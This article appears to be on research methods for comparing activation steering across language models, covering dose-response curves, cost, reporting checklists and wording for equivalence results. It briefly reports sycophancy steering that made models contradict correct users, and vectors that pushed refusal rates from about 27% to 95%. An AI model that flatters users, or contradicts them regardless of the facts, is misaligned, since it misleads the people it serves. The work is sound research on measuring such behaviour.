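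The second readout can also show that the vector does something other than its name suggests. Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in two models, scoring the answers in two ways. Steering raised the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. In those three, the vector seems to have made the model contradict the user rather than stick to the facts. Most papers on sycophancy would report only the test in which the user is wrong.

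### A worked example

Suppose a behaviour never appears without steering and would appear in every answer at the maximal effect. Both models' curves have k = 2, and strengths are fractions of stream length. Model A has an EC50 of 0.10 and a highest tolerated strength of 0.25, while model B has an EC50 of 0.20 and a highest tolerated strength of 0.30. At these highest tolerated strengths, A's effect is 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.10²), or 86%, and B's is 0.30² / (0.30² + 0.20²), or 69%.

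| Measurement | Model A | Model B | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect at a strength of 0.10 | 50% | 20% | A responds more at this strength |
| EC50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | A needs half as much strength, in this unit |
| Effect at the highest tolerated strength | 86% | 69% | Steering can move A further within these limits |
| Maximal effect | 100% | 100% | None, because neither sweep reaches it |

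With 200 prompts per model and independent errors, the 95% interval for the first difference runs from 21 to 39 points. This is strong evidence that the models differ at 0.10, but the same difference could arise if B had the same EC50 as A and a much lower maximum.

The difference at the limits is 17 points, with an interval from 9 to 25. It supports a claim about efficacy in the practical sense, but not a claim that B has a lower maximum. The two maxima are equal, and B would also reach 86% if its text stayed usable up to a strength of 0.50.

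The comparison of potency depends on the unit of steering strength, but the comparison of efficacy does not. Suppose A's streams are 7 times as long as its natural contrasts and B's are 3.5 times as long. Measured in natural contrasts, both EC50s are 0.7, so the difference in potency disappears. The effects at the limits are still 86% and 69%, because the limit is 2.5 times the EC50 for A and only 1.5 times for B, whatever the unit. A paper on these models would therefore have to name the unit for a claim about potency, but not for one about efficacy.

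The EC50 also depends on the curve's maximum, which has to be extrapolated for B because its sweep stops at 69%. A curve with a maximum of 85%, an EC50 of 0.163 and k = 2.4 stays within 3 points of B's true curve at every strength up to 0.30. With 200 prompts, the standard error of a single rate is up to 3.5 points, so the two curves would be hard to distinguish from the data. Yet B's EC50 is 2 times A's on the true curve and 1.6 times A's on the alternative. The strength at which the behaviour appears in half of B's answers changes far less, from 0.20 on the true curve to 0.19 on the alternative. Researchers should report that strength beside the EC50.

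### What it costs

For each model, the search takes 8 layers × 5 strengths × 40 prompts, or 1,600 generations. The final sweep takes 8 strengths × 200 prompts × 6 directions (the steering vector and five random ones), or 9,600. Two models need 22,400 steered generations, plus 400 without steering.

At 200 tokens per answer, that is about 4.5 million tokens. A set-up that produces 1,000 tokens a second would finish in about 75 minutes. A 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly ten times as much computation as a 7-billion one. The capability tests and the scoring of answers require additional computation.

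Cost is a more serious objection for surveys. Seventeen models, the number in Wu and colleagues' study, would need about 190,000 generations. A reduced version saves most of this:

- Try five strengths at one middle layer, with 40 prompts (200 generations).
- Try eight layers at the best of those strengths, with the same prompts (320).
- Run the steering vector at five strengths on 100 new prompts (500).
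- Run five random directions on those prompts, only at the highest strength (500).

The reduced version requires 1,520 generations per model, about a seventh of the full version. It is less precise, with the standard error of a difference between two rates near 50% rising from 5 to 7 percentage points. Five strengths are also too few to estimate the EC50 well. The reduced version can detect large differences in how far steering can move the models, but researchers should not report a potency ratio from it.

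Steering only at the layers where d′, the separation between the two kinds of example, is highest would save more computation. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, the top three layers recovered a median of 97% of the best layer's improvement on multiple-choice questions, but the loss was uneven across behaviors, as the results for hallucination show.

| Model | Gain at the best layer | Gain with the top three layers by d′ |
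|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 64 points | 44 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 points | 30 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 38 points |

Llama gains more than Qwen with the full search but less with the shortcut. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so chance could explain the change in order. But using the shortcut instead of the full search lowered Gemma's result by 20 points and did not lower Qwen's, so the shortcut is risky for comparing models.

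### What to report

Medical researchers already have a checklist for studies that vary a dose. In *Enhancing reporting quality and impact of early phase dose-finding clinical trials*, Yap, Solovyeva and colleagues (2023) ask researchers to report the planned doses and the reasons for them, the results and harms at each dose, and any doses added later. They wrote the checklist partly because a review of 476 trial reports had found that fewer than a quarter explained the choice of starting dose. The following table adapts the idea to steering.

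| Item | What to report for each model |
|---|---|
| Claim | Potency, efficacy or mechanism, and whether it was planned or exploratory |
| Model | Exact checkpoint, numerical precision and prompt format |
| Vector | Source and number of examples, method, and cosine between vectors from two halves |
| Position | Layer, fraction of depth and steered tokens |
| Search | Every layer and strength tried, number of prompts and selection rule |
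| Scale | Raw coefficients, median stream length and length of the natural contrast |
| Limits | Permitted loss of coherence and capability, and highest tolerated strength |
| Readouts | Both measures, with the unsteered result on each |
| Sweep | Effect with its interval, changed answers and invalid answers at every strength |
| Controls | Number of random directions and the range of their effects |
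| Curve | Shapes tried, EC50 with its interval, and strength needed for a fixed effect |
| Difference | Estimate and 95% interval in both units and on both readouts |
| Margin | Smallest difference that matters, the reason for it and when it was set |
| Departures | Changes to the plan, dropped settings and failed runs |

Some papers already nearly meet the requirements for the sweep and controls. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports the share of 100 prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused at each of four steering strengths, with standard errors and rates of degenerate output. Refusals rose from roughly 27% to about 95% with most of its vectors and stayed between 16% and 18% with a random direction, so a reader can compare the effect with the control at each strength.

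### How to word the result

Papers should use different wording for failing to find a difference between models and for showing that any difference is small. Showing that any difference is small requires an equivalence test, like the one for parallel dose-response curves, in which the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely inside a margin.

Suppose A's effect is 3 points larger than B's, with a standard error of 5. The 95% interval runs from −7 to +13, so the study has not detected a difference. The 90% interval runs from about −5 to +11, so the study has not shown that the models are equivalent within 10 points either. If the models are identical, with rates near 50% and independent errors, a researcher would need about 430 prompts per model for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 points. The 200 prompts in the standard sweep would give only a 28% chance.

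| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| One strength tested | "At a relative strength of 0.10, the effect was 30 points larger in A." |
| Full sweep, and the 95% interval excludes zero in one unit or on one readout | "A was more potent than B in units of stream length." |
| The difference has the same sign, and its interval excludes zero, in both units and on both readouts | "A was more potent than B in both units and on both readouts." |
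| The 95% interval includes zero, and the 90% interval extends beyond the margin | "We detected no difference. The data are compatible with an effect 7 points larger in B or 13 points larger in A." |
| The 90% interval lies inside a margin fixed beforehand | "A and B were equivalent within 10 points." |
| The 90% interval lies inside the margin, but the 95% interval excludes zero | "A responded slightly more than B, but the models were equivalent within 10 points." |
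| A vector stayed unstable, or a model tolerated no strength | "We could not compare the models." |

The sixth case is common with large samples. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points to compare scores in the two languages. Four models had statistically detectable gaps, all of 4.8 points or less, and the paper calls them "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

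Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the data, because someone who chooses it afterward can make almost any pair of models count as equivalent. *PRISM* (2026), a steering study, tested five differences against a 7-point margin that a reviewer had suggested after the results were known, and all five passed. *PRISM* rightly labels the test exploratory and says that nobody had established 7 points as negligible.

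If researchers have no good reason for a particular margin, they can report the smallest one that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. This is the size of the difference plus 1.645 standard errors, or 11.2 points in the example above. The data rule out larger differences, but this isn't a finding of equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls one of its results inconclusive because the bound was too wide to be useful.

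A null result is also more convincing if the experiment could have detected a difference. Luo and colleagues recommend testing directions whose alignment with the real vector is known, to see how much alignment their statistic can detect. To check a model comparison, a researcher could take two copies of one model and secretly halve every vector added to the second. Applying the standard should give a potency ratio of 2. If it shows no difference, it would probably also miss a twofold difference between Llama and Qwen.

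### Objections

Giving every model its own best layer and strength hides real differences in where steering works best and how much strength it needs. The reporting table therefore includes the chosen layers and strengths. Choosing layers separately made the comparison of effects fairer, but the later layers in Qwen2.5 are still a finding about that model. A study of what happens when users apply one published coefficient to several models should test that coefficient on each model and describe the result as a difference at that coefficient.

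The limits on coherence and capability are harder to defend, because they depend on how much damage the researchers consider acceptable. A strict limit could make B look less steerable, and a loose one could make the two models look equal. Researchers can reduce this problem by plotting the effect against the damage for both models, so that readers can apply their own limit. If the curves cross, which model is more steerable depends on the limit, and the paper should not give a single ranking.

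Outsiders can't add vectors to the activations of closed models. The companies that own these models could still follow the standard and publish the reporting table, because relative strengths, intervals and results for random directions reveal far less than the weights would. An outside group could write the plan and supply the final prompts so that the company doesn't choose them. Without the company's cooperation, outsiders can only vary something in the prompt, such as the number of examples of a behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues' account suggests that this may act somewhat like steering, but the resulting curve would be evidence about prompting, not about the model's response to a vector.

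The full nine-step standard is for papers that put a difference between models in the abstract, where readers will take it as a fact about the models. If reviewers demanded it for every experiment, it would discourage exploration. A quick test at one strength is a sensible way to find out whether a difference is worth studying, and the first row of the wording table allows it. Unplanned analyses can also be the most interesting part of a paper. Luo and colleagues had not planned to measure how closely their control vectors resembled the real one, but the measurement explained why some controls worked almost as well. They labelled it as unplanned and left the verdict of their original test unchanged.
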